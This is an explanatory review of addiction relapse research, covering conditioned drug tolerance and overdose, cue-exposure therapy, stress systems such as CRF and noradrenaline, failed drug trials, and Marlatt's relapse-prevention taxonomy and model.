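Siegel (2016), in *The Heroin Overdose Mystery*, describes K.J., a man in Budapest who had used heroin for about four years, normally at home with his wife. In January 1999, the couple agreed to stop. That day he secretly injected in a public toilet, where he had never used before, and died. He had taken about as much as the day before, and other people who bought from the same dealer came to no harm.

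Siegel and his colleagues had already tested the idea in rats in 1982. The rats received 15 injections of heroin at rising doses in one place, and sugar water in another place on the days between. Then they all received almost twice their highest previous dose of heroin. According to Florida Tech's *Classically Conditioned Drug Tolerance*, 32% of those injected in the usual heroin place died, compared with 64% of those injected in the sugar-water place. Rats that had never had heroin were more likely to die than either group, so some of the protection did not depend on the place.

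Newer work has begun to locate this effect in the brain. Perez, Mineur and colleagues (2025), in *An Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neuronal Ensemble Controls Contextual Opioid Analgesic Tolerance*, gave male mice fentanyl in one setting and salt water in another. After seven doses, fentanyl relieved pain only half as well as at first, but it worked much better when given in the salt-water setting or a new one. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the frontal brain, also reversed the tolerance. Reactivating cells there that had been active during tolerance made the tolerance persist in the salt-water setting. The experiment measured pain relief, so it is only indirect evidence about fatal overdoses.

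The human evidence is thinner. When Siegel interviewed ten people who had survived heroin overdoses, seven described something new about the circumstances of the overdose, according to *A case report*. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how often the same people had injected in new circumstances without harm.

Siegel also doubts that a loss of tolerance during abstinence explains many overdoses. He cites evidence that tolerance can last for months or years, and a study of dead users' hair that found few signs of a recent break from drugs. His doubt goes too far for people who have just left treatment, who die at much higher rates than people still in it. If Nadia comes home after a month of detoxification and dies after injecting in her own kitchen, an unfamiliar place can't be the cause, because all the usual cues are there. Lost tolerance and unfamiliar places probably both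 raise the risk of overdose, and they would be most dangerous together, when someone whose tolerance has faded hides in an unfamiliar place to use.

### A session of cue exposure

Cue exposure therapy tries to weaken patients' responses to drug cues, as extinction does in rats. A therapist might put a glass of Daniel's favourite beer in front of him and ask him to hold it, smell it and rate his craving every few minutes without drinking. The craving rises, then usually fades, and the therapist ends the exercise once it is low. They repeat this over several sessions. A smoker would watch and smell a burning cigarette, and someone like Nadia might handle a tourniquet and a loaded syringe.

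Exposure works well for phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder, as Martin and colleagues (2010) point out, which makes its poor record in addiction more surprising. Conklin and Tiffany (2002), in *Applying extinction research and theory to cue-exposure addiction treatments*, pooled the trials available at the time and found no consistent evidence that cue exposure helped. The average effect was about 0.09 standard deviations, which means the average patient given cue exposure did better than about 54% of the comparison group, and the treatment could easily have had no effect.

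Later results for alcohol are a little better. Mellentin and colleagues (2017) combined seven controlled trials and found that cue exposure had little or no extra benefit for how much or how often people drank, but a moderate benefit for how long they went before relapsing. Cue exposure looked weaker when the comparison treatment was cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change the thoughts and habits that lead to drinking. Mellentin and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality. The trials had a high risk of bias and inconsistent results, and some unfavourable results may never have been published.

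Cue exposure therapy may even harm people addicted to opioids. In *Estrogen receptor beta signaling enhances extinction memory recall for heroin-conditioned cues*, Carter, Costa and colleagues (2024) say they know of only one trial. Patients who received cue exposure had weaker physical reactions to heroin cues but reported no less craving, and they dropped out and relapsed more often. In theory, the therapy could also make a later relapse more dangerous, because the learned part of tolerance can undergo extinction, as Siegel and Ramos note. Handling syringes without heroin might teach Nadia's body to stop preparing for the drug.

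### Attempts to repair it

Conklin and Tiffany were not surprised by the failures of cue exposure therapy. Animal research had shown how fragile extinction is and had suggested ways to strengthen it, but therapists rarely used them.

The most obvious weakness is that extinction happens in the clinic. Daniel may learn that beer leads to nothing in a therapist's office, just as the rats learned that the lever led to nothing in room B. Therapists could run sessions in several places to teach him a more general lesson, but this works only some of the time, even in animals. In 1998, Gunther and colleagues found that extinction in several settings reduced the return of fear in rats, but in 2006 Bouton's laboratory reported that it did not necessarily do so.

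Patients could also carry a reminder of the clinic with them. Collins and Brandon (2002) repeatedly showed alcohol to student drinkers until they reacted less to it. When the students moved to another room, their urge to drink and their salivation partly returned, but less so if the researchers brought a few distinctive objects from the first room. This is useful evidence that renewal happens with alcohol cues in people, and it suggests that a simple reminder could reduce it. But the students were not dependent on alcohol, and the researchers tested their reactions soon afterwards. Daniel would have to notice his reminder weeks later, in a bar, while a friend offered him a beer.

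Virtual reality can simulate a bar in the clinic, and it does provoke craving. In one experiment covered by Seow and colleagues, a virtual methamphetamine scene raised craving more than a video did. But provoking craving is only the first step towards extinguishing it. In a trial reported by Pericot-Valverde and colleagues (2019), adding virtual cue exposure to cognitive behavioural therapy did not help more smokers to quit. A virtual bar may still feel like part of the clinic. *The clinical potential of augmented reality* (Vinci and colleagues, 2020) proposes placing computer-generated cues in the person's real surroundings. A smoker could then practise at their own kitchen table, which addresses that problem more directly.

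Extinction also fades with time, so some researchers are trying to make it last. In Carter and colleagues' rats, one hour of extinction left a weak memory the next day. An experimental drug that activates one type of oestrogen receptor strengthened that memory in both sexes, and with a longer session the benefit was still there three weeks later. *A single extinction-based treatment with N-Acetylcysteine produces long-term reduction in cocaine relapse* (2026) reports lasting effects in rats from combining extinction with N-acetylcysteine, a compound sold as a food supplement. Its tests included one after 28 days. In both experiments, however, extinction took place in the chamber where the rats had learned to take the drug, so neither shows whether treatment in a clinic would still protect someone in a bar.

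Therapists may also be extinguishing too few cues. They can show Daniel a beer, but they can't reproduce his friend, a Friday evening or the feeling of having had half a glass. Siegel and Ramos think the early effects of a drug can be an especially important cue, because they reliably come just before the later, larger ones. In one experiment, rats regularly received a small dose of alcohol an hour before a big one. They later tolerated the big dose only when the small one came first. For twenty years, more beer has followed Daniel's first few mouthfuls, and a session in which he never drinks doesn't weaken that connection.

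### A reminder before extinction

The reminder method is a more ambitious approach that aims to rewrite the original memory while it is briefly unstable. If this worked, patients wouldn't have to rely on fragile new learning carrying over from one place to another.

Xue and colleagues (2012) tested this in rats and in people who had stopped using heroin. The rats had a brief reminder of the drug cues, then a long extinction session. A reminder 10 minutes or an hour before the session reduced later drug seeking, but one six hours before did not. All these rats had the same amount of exposure, so the timing must have made the difference. The people watched a short heroin video before long sessions of heroin cues. Those who saw it 10 minutes beforehand craved heroin less when they met the cues again, even six months later. The researchers measured craving, so the result doesn't show whether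 fewer people went back to heroin.

Later rat experiments addressed some of the weaknesses of ordinary extinction. *Post-retrieval Extinction Prevents Reconsolidation of Methamphetamine Memory Traces* used the ABA design, with the reminders and extinction in room B, and reports that the method also worked against renewal when rats returned to room A. The groups had only eight to ten rats each. *A novel UCS memory retrieval-extinction procedure to inhibit relapse to drug seeking* used a small dose of cocaine as the reminder. This protected rats even against cocaine cues that had not appeared during extinction, presumably because the drug is connected to all of them. Few clinics would want to use this method, because it requires giving cocaine to patients who have just stopped taking it.

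The most informative human test is a trial by Germeroth and colleagues (2017), which randomly assigned 88 smokers who wanted to quit to watch either a smoking video or a neutral one. Both groups were then exposed to smoking cues for an hour, and the procedure was repeated on a second day. A month later, those who had seen the smoking video craved cigarettes less, even when they saw cues that were not used in the sessions, and smoked about two fewer cigarettes a day. But they did not go longer before their first lapse, and they were no less likely to relapse. This is promising for about two hours of treatment, but the effect is much weaker than we would expect if the treatment had erased the memory.

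The results in smokers and heroin patients suggest that better extinction may not be enough, because cue exposure targets the reaction to a cue, and that reaction is only loosely connected to whether someone uses. Mellentin and colleagues found larger long-term benefits when therapists combined cue exposure with practice in coping with urges, so some of the benefit may come from rehearsing what to do when craving comes. Holding a beer in a clinic won't teach Daniel how to refuse one from a friend, and he could still order one because he is lonely and expects it to help.

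## Stress as a trigger

Loneliness is one of many troubles that people blame for a relapse. *New Findings on Biological Factors Predicting Addiction Relapse Vulnerability* (Sinha, 2011) reports that the reasons patients give most often include stress, low mood, anxiety, drug cues, boredom and the lack of a job or family life. If Daniel had lost his job the day before he went to the bar, he would probably have blamed that loss for his drinking, perhaps correctly.

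Stress is the mind and body's response to a threat or strain, and a stressor is its cause. Some stressors last minutes, such as an electric shock or a job interview, and others last months, such as debt. Nearly all the experiments use short stressors.

### Two stress systems that share a chemical

The best-known stress system is the HPA axis, named after the hypothalamus, the pituitary and the adrenal glands. Suppose Nadia opens a letter from her landlord telling her to leave:

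1. Her hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, releases corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF).
2. CRF makes the pituitary gland just below it release a hormone called ACTH into the blood.
3. ACTH makes the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, release cortisol. Cortisol frees up energy and also acts back on the brain and pituitary to shut the chain down.

In rats, the final hormone is corticosterone.

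Nerve cells outside this chain also use CRF as a messenger, particularly in the extended amygdala, a group of brain regions involved in fear and anxiety. *Stress, Dysregulation of Drug Reward Pathways, and the Transition to Drug Dependence* reports that this second CRF system becomes active when animals escalate their drug intake or become dependent.

The two systems are easy to confuse because both use CRF. Researchers who study people usually measure cortisol because it requires only a blood or saliva sample, but cortisol levels are a poor measure of CRF activity in the amygdala.

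### Fifteen shocks

In a 1995 experiment, Shaham and Stewart studied male and female rats that had taken heroin for 12 hours a day over 12 days. After one to two weeks of extinction, the researchers gave each rat about 15 half-second footshocks, spread over the ten minutes just before a test. The rats began seeking heroin again, much as they did after a small dose of the drug. The shocks still had this effect after another four to six weeks without heroin.

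Shaham and Stewart also tested whether any unpleasant state would restart heroin seeking. They gave rats morphine and then naltrexone, which brings on sudden withdrawal, and the rats did not resume heroin seeking. Shock and morphine both raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, so the researchers suggested that stress revives drug seeking by acting on some of the same brain systems as heroin. The withdrawal test is less convincing than it looks, though, because naltrexone also blocks heroin's effects, which might discourage a rat from seeking heroin however bad it feels.

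Other laboratories soon found that shocks revive the seeking of cocaine, alcohol, nicotine and methamphetamine. *Anti-stress neuropharmacological mechanisms and targets for addiction treatment* lists further stressors that can increase drug seeking or drug taking, including isolation, defeat by another animal, cold water and hunger. But the effect has limits:

- **Some stressors fail.** A day without food revives heroin seeking, but restraining the rat in an unfamiliar place does not. A signal that the rat has learned to associate with shock usually fails too, perhaps because frightened rats freeze and a frozen rat can't press a lever. In *Individual Vulnerability to Stress Is Associated With Increased Demand for Intravenous Heroin*, a repeat of an earlier swimming ordeal did not revive heroin seeking, though heroin cues did.
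- **Place matters.** Shalev and colleagues reported in 2000 that shocks revived heroin seeking when rats received them in the drug chamber, but not when they received them somewhere new.
- **Drug cues matter.** In a 2005 experiment by Shelton and Beardsley, shocks revived cocaine seeking only if the cue that used to accompany each infusion was present.
- **Time matters.** Shocks had no effect one day after the last heroin session. The effect was largest after 6 or 12 days, and rats still showed it after 66.
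- **Past intake matters.** The effect is stronger and more reliable in rats that have had a drug for 6 to 11 hours a day than in those that have had it for one or two.

Footshock mostly fails to make male rats seek food again, which could mean that stress has a special connection with drugs. However, those experiments often used short daily sessions, and footshock often fails to revive cocaine seeking in short sessions too.

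### How researchers ruled out the cortisol surge

In *Corticotropin-releasing factor, but not corticosterone, is involved in stress-induced relapse to heroin-seeking*, Shaham and colleagues (1997) separated the roles of the two stress systems in relapse. Their experiments and later work gradually built an explanation of how stress triggers relapse.

The surge of corticosterone does not seem to drive heroin seeking after shock. Shaham and colleagues removed the adrenal glands, which make the hormone, from trained rats, and the rats responded to shock at least as strongly as before. Metyrapone, a drug that stops the body making corticosterone, did not prevent the effect either.

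Injecting corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF) into the brain's fluid-filled spaces revived heroin seeking without any shock. A CRF blocker injected the same way reduced the effect of shock. It reduced the effect of a small dose of heroin less consistently, which suggests that stress and the drug itself act partly through different routes. Shalev, Finnie and colleagues (2006), in *A role for corticotropin-releasing factor, but not corticosterone, in acute food-deprivation-induced reinstatement*, found the same pattern with hunger as the stressor. Blocking CRF stopped the heroin seeking, while removing the adrenal glands made no difference.

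Erb and Stewart injected a blocker of corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF) into single brain regions of rats trained on cocaine. The blocker reduced shock-induced cocaine seeking when injected into the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), part of the extended amygdala, but not when injected into the neighbouring central amygdala. In a further experiment, researchers shut down the central amygdala on one side of the brain and blocked CRF in the BNST on the other. This left one of the two regions working on each side but broke the connection between them on both, and shocks triggered less cocaine seeking. The central amygdala therefore probably supplies some of the CRF that acts in the BNST.

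Noradrenaline is a chemical messenger that makes the brain and body alert. Clonidine and lofexidine reduce its release by activating alpha-2 receptors, which inhibit the cells that make it. Erb, Hitchcott and colleagues found in *Alpha-2 adrenergic receptor agonists block stress-induced reinstatement of cocaine seeking* that both drugs prevented rats from seeking cocaine after an electric shock, but not after a dose of cocaine. The doses that worked also suppressed noradrenaline release during shock.

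In 2009, Brown and colleagues found that injecting noradrenaline into rats' brains made them seek cocaine, and that a CRF blocker reduced this effect. When they injected CRF instead, clonidine did not stop the rats from seeking cocaine. Noradrenaline therefore seems to act before CRF. From the BNST, the signal appears to reach the dopamine cells that help drive reward seeking.

These results are convincing for rats shocked in a drug chamber, but they don't show that the adrenal hormone is irrelevant to relapse. Metyrapone given on its own made rats seek heroin, which would be surprising if the hormone were irrelevant and the drug did nothing but block it. Metyrapone also activates the central amygdala, which may explain the result. Some evidence suggests that rats need the hormone during heavy cocaine use for stress to affect them later. In *requisite role of basolateral amygdala glucocorticoid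 receptor*, a drug that blocks the hormone's receptors in another part of the amygdala reduced cocaine seeking when rats returned to their old drug chamber. The hormone may therefore matter more for old settings than for sudden shocks.

### Imagined stress and later relapse

Researchers can't give patients electric shocks to provoke drug seeking, so Rajita Sinha developed a milder method, guided imagery. In one of her studies, 54 cocaine patients in an inpatient unit spent five minutes imagining a different scene in each of three sessions, in random order: a recent stressful event from their own life, a situation involving drugs, or something relaxing. The researchers measured craving, anxiety, heart rate and hormones.

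In these experiments, the stressful scene increases craving even though it contains no drugs. Since the same person imagines all the scenes, this is good evidence that stress can cause craving. Sinha describes follow-up studies in which researchers tracked patients' drug use for 90 days after they went home from the laboratory sessions. Cocaine and alcohol patients who craved more after stress tended to relapse sooner. So did those who craved more after drug or alcohol scenes.

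*Reactivity to laboratory stress provocation predicts relapse to cocaine* (2010) tested other stressors on 53 cocaine-dependent people. They took a social stress test, received an injection of the stress hormone CRF and, separately, saw cocaine cues. About 72% used cocaine again within roughly a month. The craving and stress that participants felt after the CRF injection and after the cues predicted who would use.

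The hormone results are harder to make sense of:

| People | Hormone pattern linked to a worse outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine inpatients | Larger ACTH and cortisol response to stress | More cocaine used, but no earlier relapse |
| Cocaine users given the social stress test | Smaller hormone response | More likely to use |
| Alcohol inpatients | More cortisol for each unit of ACTH | Earlier relapse (risk more than doubled) |
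| Smokers, one study | Smaller ACTH and cortisol response | Worse outcome after quitting |
| Smokers, another study | Larger cortisol response | Gave in to smoking sooner in the laboratory |
| People on methadone or buprenorphine | More cortisol when they met drug cues | More relapse |

Sinha concludes that a disturbed HPA axis is associated with a higher risk of relapse. That may be true, but if both large and small responses count as evidence for it, almost any result would fit. In the alcohol patients, the measure that predicted relapse was taken during the relaxing session, so it describes their resting state, not their reaction to stress. The rat experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that cortisol is a rough sign of how ill or strained someone is and does little to cause relapse.

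Stress-induced craving may also be a sign that a patient has a harder life. Patients imagine events from their own lives, so someone with a violent partner has a more upsetting scene to imagine than someone who missed a train. Her situation at home could explain both her strong craving in the laboratory and her early relapse, even if she was calm on the day she relapsed. Sinha acknowledges that laboratory studies provide only limited evidence that stress causes relapse, as opposed to craving.

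### The CRF blockers that failed

Blocking CRF in patients should be a more direct test, and the animal evidence for trying it was unusually strong. Shaham, Erb and colleagues (1998) showed in *CP-154,526, a selective, non-peptide antagonist of the corticotropin-releasing factor receptor* that blocking CRF1, one type of CRF receptor, reduced heroin and cocaine seeking after shock. Several laboratories later reported that CRF blockers also reduced withdrawal symptoms and escalating drug intake.

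Kwako and colleagues (2015) gave anxious people with alcohol dependence a CRF1 blocker, pexacerfont, at 300 mg a day for a week and then 100 mg a day for 23 days. The drug had no effect on craving after stress or alcohol cues, and it didn't reduce anxiety or change the brain's response to alcohol-related and emotional pictures. A second drug, verucerfont, also failed to reduce craving in anxious women with alcohol dependence, according to *Stress as a Risk Factor for Substance Use Disorders*.

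Enough pexacerfont probably reached the brain. *Corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF) in brain aging* reports that the drug's concentration in the fluid around the brain should have been enough to occupy nearly 90% of CRF1 receptors. Verucerfont had some effect, since it blocked a hormone response of the HPA axis, but such a response is a poor guide to what a drug does in the amygdala.

*Corticotropin Releasing Hormone Signaling in the Bed Nuclei of the Stria Terminalis* suggests two reasons the drugs may have failed. The more plausible is that the trials didn't match the phase of addiction that the animal experiments modelled. In *Interaction between corticotropin-releasing factor, orexin, and dynorphin in the infralimbic cortex*, CRF1 blockers reduced drinking in dependent animals but often had no effect on non-dependent ones. The patients were dependent, so that difference alone can't explain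 the failure, but they may have been past the weeks when CRF is most active. The other suggested reason is that the drugs acted throughout the brain, while researchers often inject rats in a single region. This explains little, because CRF blockers also work in rats when they reach the whole brain.

The stressors also differed. The rats received shocks that they couldn't predict or stop, while the patients sat in a chair and remembered an argument. CRF might matter in the response to shocks but hardly at all in the response to a remembered argument.

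Another possibility is that the CRF system matters less in primates. A CRF blocker did not reduce cocaine taking in monkeys, and *Depressive disorders* reports that CRF1 blockers have also failed in depression, which researchers had expected them to treat. These failures make it harder to attribute the alcohol results to the details of those trials. Still, both alcohol trials measured craving, which is only loosely related to use, so they don't show whether a CRF1 blocker would prevent relapse.

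### Drugs that act on noradrenaline

Drugs that act on the noradrenaline system have done better, though not consistently. Clonidine, lofexidine and guanfacine activate alpha-2 receptors. Prazosin instead blocks one of the receptors that noradrenaline acts on.

| Drug and dose | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lofexidine, 2.4 mg a day | Opioid users on naltrexone | Less craving after stress and after cues |
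| Clonidine, 0.1 or 0.2 mg | Cocaine users | Less craving after stress and after cues |
| Guanfacine, 3 mg a day | Smokers | Less craving and less smoking after stress |
| Guanfacine, 2 or 3 mg a day | Cocaine users | Less cocaine craving in women but not in men |
| Guanfacine, a single 2 mg dose | Cocaine users | No effect on craving |
| Prazosin, 16 mg a day | Alcohol users | Less craving after stress |

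Those were all laboratory studies, but two trials followed people in daily life. Kowalczyk and colleagues (2014) recruited heroin users who were taking buprenorphine and had initially abstained with the help of rewards. For 14 weeks, 61 of them took clonidine and 57 took a placebo. A lapse meant a urine sample that was positive for opioids or missing, and a relapse meant consecutive lapses. The clonidine group went about 35 days without a lapse on average, compared with 25 for the placebo group, and reported less craving when stressed. But once someone had lapsed, clonidine did not make a relapse less likely.

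Krupitsky and colleagues (2013) tested guanfacine for six months in people taking naltrexone for opioid addiction, with about 75 in each group. People on guanfacine reported less stress and craving, but they relapsed just as often. The dose was 1 mg a day, a third of the dose that worked in smokers, so it may have been too low. But it did reduce stress and craving, and if those were driving relapse, relapse should have fallen somewhat too.

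Clonidine's success is encouraging and fits the idea that stress contributes more to a first lapse than to what happens afterwards. It doesn't prove that idea, because clonidine also lowered craving at calm moments. In rats, drugs of this kind mostly don't reduce drug seeking triggered by cues, but in people they reduced craving after both cues and stress. Drug cues may themselves be stressful for someone trying to abstain. Nadia, for example, may find a syringe frightening as well as tempting. Another possible explanation is that these drugs dull every kind of craving by making people less alert.

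Researchers have also tested the reverse with yohimbine, which blocks the alpha-2 brake, so noradrenaline rises and people feel anxious. In laboratory studies, it increased craving for alcohol and strengthened the craving that cocaine cues produced. Greenwald and colleagues (2013) let opioid users work for either an opioid or money, and yohimbine made them work harder for the opioid. This is better evidence than a craving score because the participants gave up something to get the drug. However, yohimbine also seems to make rats press levers whether or not they have a history of taking drugs, so its effect may not come from stress.

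### Does stress act alone?

Stress might cause relapse by itself, or it might make drug cues harder to resist. People might also blame stress afterwards for a relapse that would have happened anyway.

A problem with the older research is that people may blame stress for relapses it didn't cause. *Effect of stress on opioid-seeking behavior* (1996) notes that the evidence for stress playing a role in opioid use came from users' own reports of troubled lives. Suppose 100 people leave treatment, 20 of them relapse in a particular week, and half of all 100 have a serious argument or money trouble that week. Even if stress has no effect, about ten of those who relapse will have had one of these troubles, and a researcher who interviews only people who relapsed will hear ten convincing stories about stress. Drug use also causes arguments and money trouble, so the stress may have followed the relapse.

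Sinha's *How Does Stress Lead to Risk of Alcohol Relapse?* cites evidence from following people over time that severely stressful events after treatment raise the risk of drinking again, regardless of drinking history. The link is therefore unlikely to come only from people blaming stress after they relapse, though someone who has secretly started drinking may also be more likely to lose a job. Studies of everyday stress are less consistent, and real-time records from smokers show only a weak link between bad moods and lapses.

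The rat experiments support the second possibility. Shocks had little effect on drug seeking in an unfamiliar place, and little effect on cocaine seeking when the drug's cue was missing. When the cue was present, shocks increased both cocaine and alcohol seeking. The evidence in people is mixed. *A Prospective Study of Stress and Alcohol Craving in Heavy Drinkers* (2018) cites two studies in which stress strengthened the craving produced by alcohol cues and two in which it did not. It also says that stress produces more distress than alcohol cues do, but less craving.

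On this evidence, stress probably makes people more vulnerable to a drug that is already on their minds or within reach. If Daniel loses his job, he may feel terrible but stay sober through an evening with his sister, who doesn't drink. In his old bar, the same news could lead him to drink. Sudden stress and lasting misery may work differently. Wunsch and colleagues found no lasting low mood in their rats, but they note that rats given rising doses of opioids by an experimenter often show it, sometimes more after several weeks than after one. For Nadia, months of anxiety and joylessness after quitting heroin could be a reason to use even on a day when nothing has gone wrong.

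Control over a stressor may matter as well. As of 2016, every stressor that had revived drug seeking in rats was one the animal could neither predict nor stop. In other experiments, rats and people react less strongly to a stressor when they have some warning of it or control over it. A letter from the landlord might therefore be less likely to trigger a relapse in Nadia if she knows whom to call.

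## High-risk situations and relapse-prevention therapy

The psychologist Alan Marlatt put coping at the centre of his theory of relapse. On his account, the landlord's letter puts Nadia at risk, but whether she uses heroin depends largely on how she copes with it. Knowing whom to call is one way of coping. Relapse-prevention therapy, which is based on this theory, teaches patients to recognise high-risk situations and has them practise ways of coping.

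Many older programmes avoided discussing relapse because staff thought that doing so gave patients permission to use. In *Clinical Guidelines for Implementing Relapse Prevention Therapy*, Marlatt, Parks and Witkiewitz (2002) argue against this view by comparing such discussions to fire drills, which nobody expects to cause fires.

### Eight kinds of first drink

Marlatt's very influential list of high-risk situations grew out of a study of aversion therapy, which tries to make alcohol unpleasant. Interviewers asked a few dozen patients to recall their first drink in the 90 days after discharge. Marlatt and Witkiewitz (2005), in *Relapse Prevention for Alcohol and Drug Problems*, describe a sample of 70 men, while the 2002 guidelines mention 48 patients out of 65 who had drunk.

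Marlatt sorted the answers into eight categories. The examples here are invented:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| **Mainly within the person, or a reaction to events** | |
| Unpleasant emotions | Daniel drinks because he is bored and lonely on a Sunday |
| Unpleasant physical states | He drinks to dull back pain |
| Pleasant emotions | He celebrates a new job by himself |
| Testing personal control | He has one beer to see if he can stop at one |
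| Urges and temptations | He passes a bar, wants a beer and goes in |
| **Mainly involving other people** | |
| Conflict | He drinks after a row with his sister |
| Social pressure | A friend hands him a beer |
| Pleasant emotions in company | He opens champagne to toast his sister's engagement |

Some categories are subdivided, for a total of 13 codes at the most detailed level. Social pressure, for example, is direct if someone offers Daniel a beer and indirect if he only sees others drinking.

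Unpleasant emotions were the main trigger for 37% of the men. *Relapse Prevention* (Larimer, Palmer and Marlatt, 1999) attributes more than half of the episodes to unpleasant emotions and conflict together, and more than 20% to social pressure. Two raters independently classified 20 of the descriptions and agreed on 19.

These percentages, like patients' reports that stress made them relapse, reflect how people explain their drinking, which may differ from what caused it. The interviewers assumed there was a trigger when they asked what had "triggered off your need or desire to take the first drink".

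People still give similar explanations for relapse. In *Long-term relapse*, a study of alcohol relapse published in January 2026, 53% of participants gave a psychological factor as the main reason and 37% gave a social one. The study has the same weakness as Marlatt's interviews.

### How a lapse becomes a relapse

Marlatt and Judith Gordon turned the list into a model of relapse in 1985. Applied to Daniel's meeting with his friend, it works like this:

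1. **Situation.** The friend suggests a beer, which threatens Daniel's sense of control over his drinking.
2. **Coping response.** Daniel can suggest coffee instead, leave, or remind himself why he stopped. If he does one of these successfully, he becomes more confident and less likely to relapse next time.
3. **Confidence.** If he can't think of anything to do, he loses confidence that he can stay sober. Psychologists call this kind of confidence self-efficacy.
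4. **Lapse.** He also expects a beer to make the evening more fun. Low confidence and the expected pleasure together lead him to drink.
5. **Reaction to the lapse.** He decides what the beer says about him, and this affects whether he keeps drinking.

The last step involves the abstinence violation effect, the guilt and loss of perceived control that can follow when someone breaks their own rule. If Daniel thinks "I have no willpower and never will", he is blaming a flaw in himself that he sees as permanent and present in every situation. Drinking more may then relieve the guilt, and trying to stop seems pointless. If he thinks "I wasn't ready for that invitation", he has a specific problem to solve before the next one.

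Marlatt and Witkiewitz cite studies of drinkers, smokers, dieters and marijuana users in which this self-blaming reaction to a lapse predicted relapse. However, people who blame themselves may also have had a worse lapse or failed more often before, so the blame may not cause the relapse. Self-blame is also hard to measure in advance. In one study, smokers' explanations for an imagined lapse did not match their explanations for a real one.

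A 1973 experiment provides more direct evidence that beliefs affect what happens after a first drink. Marlatt and his colleagues gave alcohol-dependent people and social drinkers a first drink, then let them drink freely. The dependent people drank no more than the social drinkers when they didn't know their drinks contained alcohol, but drank more when they wrongly believed their drinks did. This is evidence against the idea that a little alcohol automatically makes a dependent person lose control. But it doesn't show that guilt made them drink more, because people who thought they were drinking alcohol may have expected to enjoy it.

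The model also covers the period before a high-risk situation, when Marlatt thought people sometimes set up a relapse through "apparently irrelevant decisions". For example, Daniel might buy whisky in case guests come, then feel that nobody could stay sober with a bottle in the house. The idea is a useful warning for patients but a weak explanation of a particular relapse, because almost any decision can look like part of a plan in hindsight.

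In therapy, Daniel would list his high-risk situations and rehearse what to do in each. He would clear his flat of alcohol, glasses and corkscrews, and look for other things to enjoy. He would also carry written instructions to stop drinking, leave and call his therapist if he lapsed. He might learn "urge surfing", which means watching a craving rise and fall like a wave without fighting it or acting on it.

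### The 1996 replication

By the 1990s, therapists and researchers widely used Marlatt's categories, but nobody had checked whether laboratories applied them consistently. The US government's alcohol research institute therefore funded the Relapse Replication and Extension Project. Three research centres recruited 563 people seeking alcohol treatment and followed them up every two months for a year. Marlatt and his colleagues trained the coders who applied the categories.

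The project's overview paper, *Replication and extension of Marlatt's taxonomy of relapse precipitants* (Lowman, Allen and colleagues, 1996), again found that unpleasant emotions and social pressure were the most common situations. But when trained raters at the three centres classified the same 149 relapses for *The Reliability of Marlatt Taxonomy for Classifying Relapses*, their agreement was too inconsistent for research. *Looking forward and back to relapse* (1996), by the project's three lead investigators, concluded that raters had difficulty agreeing when they used all three of the taxonomy's levels of detail. Agreement was more reasonable with two levels, but still varied.

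It is easy to see why. Imagine that Daniel describes his first beer as follows. He had argued with his sister two days earlier and had felt low ever since. Then he met his friend, who took him to their old bar and bought him a beer. Daniel wanted to see whether he could stop at one. Careful coders could classify this episode in at least four ways:

- **Social pressure**, because the friend supplied the beer.
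- **Conflict**, because of the argument with his sister.
- **Unpleasant emotions**, if two days is long enough for the argument itself to be over and only the low mood to remain.
- **Testing personal control**, because he wanted to see if he could stop.

The rules require coders to choose one main cause, but several causes together may have led Daniel to drink the beer. The rules also don't define how recent a "relatively recent" conflict must be. Dropping the most detailed level of the list helps when coders disagree only about whether social pressure was direct or indirect, but not when one chooses the argument and another the low mood, because those belong to different halves of the list.

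*Predictive validity of Marlatt's relapse taxonomy versus a more general relapse code* (1996) studied 300 people from six treatment facilities. The Marlatt category of an earlier relapse did not significantly predict how much people later drank or how soon they relapsed, and there was only weak evidence that it predicted the type of relapse. An alternative coding system with fewer restrictions did little better, so the poor predictions may have been due to the interviews themselves.

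The categories may also miss differences between people. In *Gender differences in relapse situations* (1996), men were more likely than women to have relapsed alone and tended to report better moods at the time, but Marlatt's categories showed no difference between the sexes. *Construct validation analyses on the Marlatt typology of relapse* compared the categories with questionnaires and diagnoses in 142 patients, and the results supported only one of the predictions.

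Larimer and colleagues object that the project was a poor test of prediction because it used relapses from before treatment, some of which may have followed a short break from drinking instead of a serious attempt to quit. The objection is reasonable, but it also raises a problem for the therapy, because therapists ask about past relapses to find out which situations will be dangerous in future. The lead investigators found that people's reasons for relapsing were only modestly consistent from one relapse to the next. If Daniel's last relapse followed an argument, his therapist should prepare him for other situations as well.

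### What survived

The lead investigators found reasonably consistent evidence that bad moods, and good moods in company, commonly precede relapse. They recommended measuring these on scales instead of putting each relapse in a single category. Daniel could then score high on both low mood and social pressure, without anyone having to decide which made him drink. Zywiak, Stout and colleagues later statistically grouped patients' answers about relapse in *Relapse-onset factors in Project MATCH*. They found three factors that matched those from other questionnaires, which suggests that a few broad dimensions are more reliable than 13 codes.

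*What predicts relapse?* (1996) followed 122 outpatients and measured possible causes of relapse every two months, so that each measurement came before the drinking it was used to predict. Bad events such as losing a job did not predict relapse at six months. The best predictors were a lack of coping skills and a belief that alcoholism is a disease.

These results support Marlatt's view that a person's response to a situation matters more than the situation itself. The researchers measured coping skills beforehand, so their ratings didn't depend on who later drank. But people with good coping skills may also have milder drinking problems or more help at home, and either could explain why they relapse less. Similarly, believing that alcoholism is a disease might make people give up on abstinence after one drink, as the abstinence violation effect predicts, or people with the worst drinking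 problems might be the most likely to hold that belief.

### The dynamic model

Critics of the original model thought it was too simple and orderly. In *Relapse prevention for alcohol and drug problems* (2004), Witkiewitz and Marlatt replaced it with a dynamic model that distinguishes lasting influences, such as family history and years of dependence, from passing ones, such as mood, craving and a momentary loss of confidence. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors* (Hendershot, Witkiewitz and colleagues, 2011) explains that the lasting influences make some people vulnerable to relapse, and the passing ones determine when it happens.

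The influences can also feed back into each other, so a small change can lead to a sudden relapse. If a neighbour unexpectedly invites Daniel in for a drink, he may feel slightly less sure of himself. He then imagines enjoying a drink and feels guilty about refusing, which lowers his confidence further. If he drinks, his mood and confidence change again.

Researchers have tried to capture this with catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about sudden jumps. A standard version uses the equation

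y³ − by − a = 0

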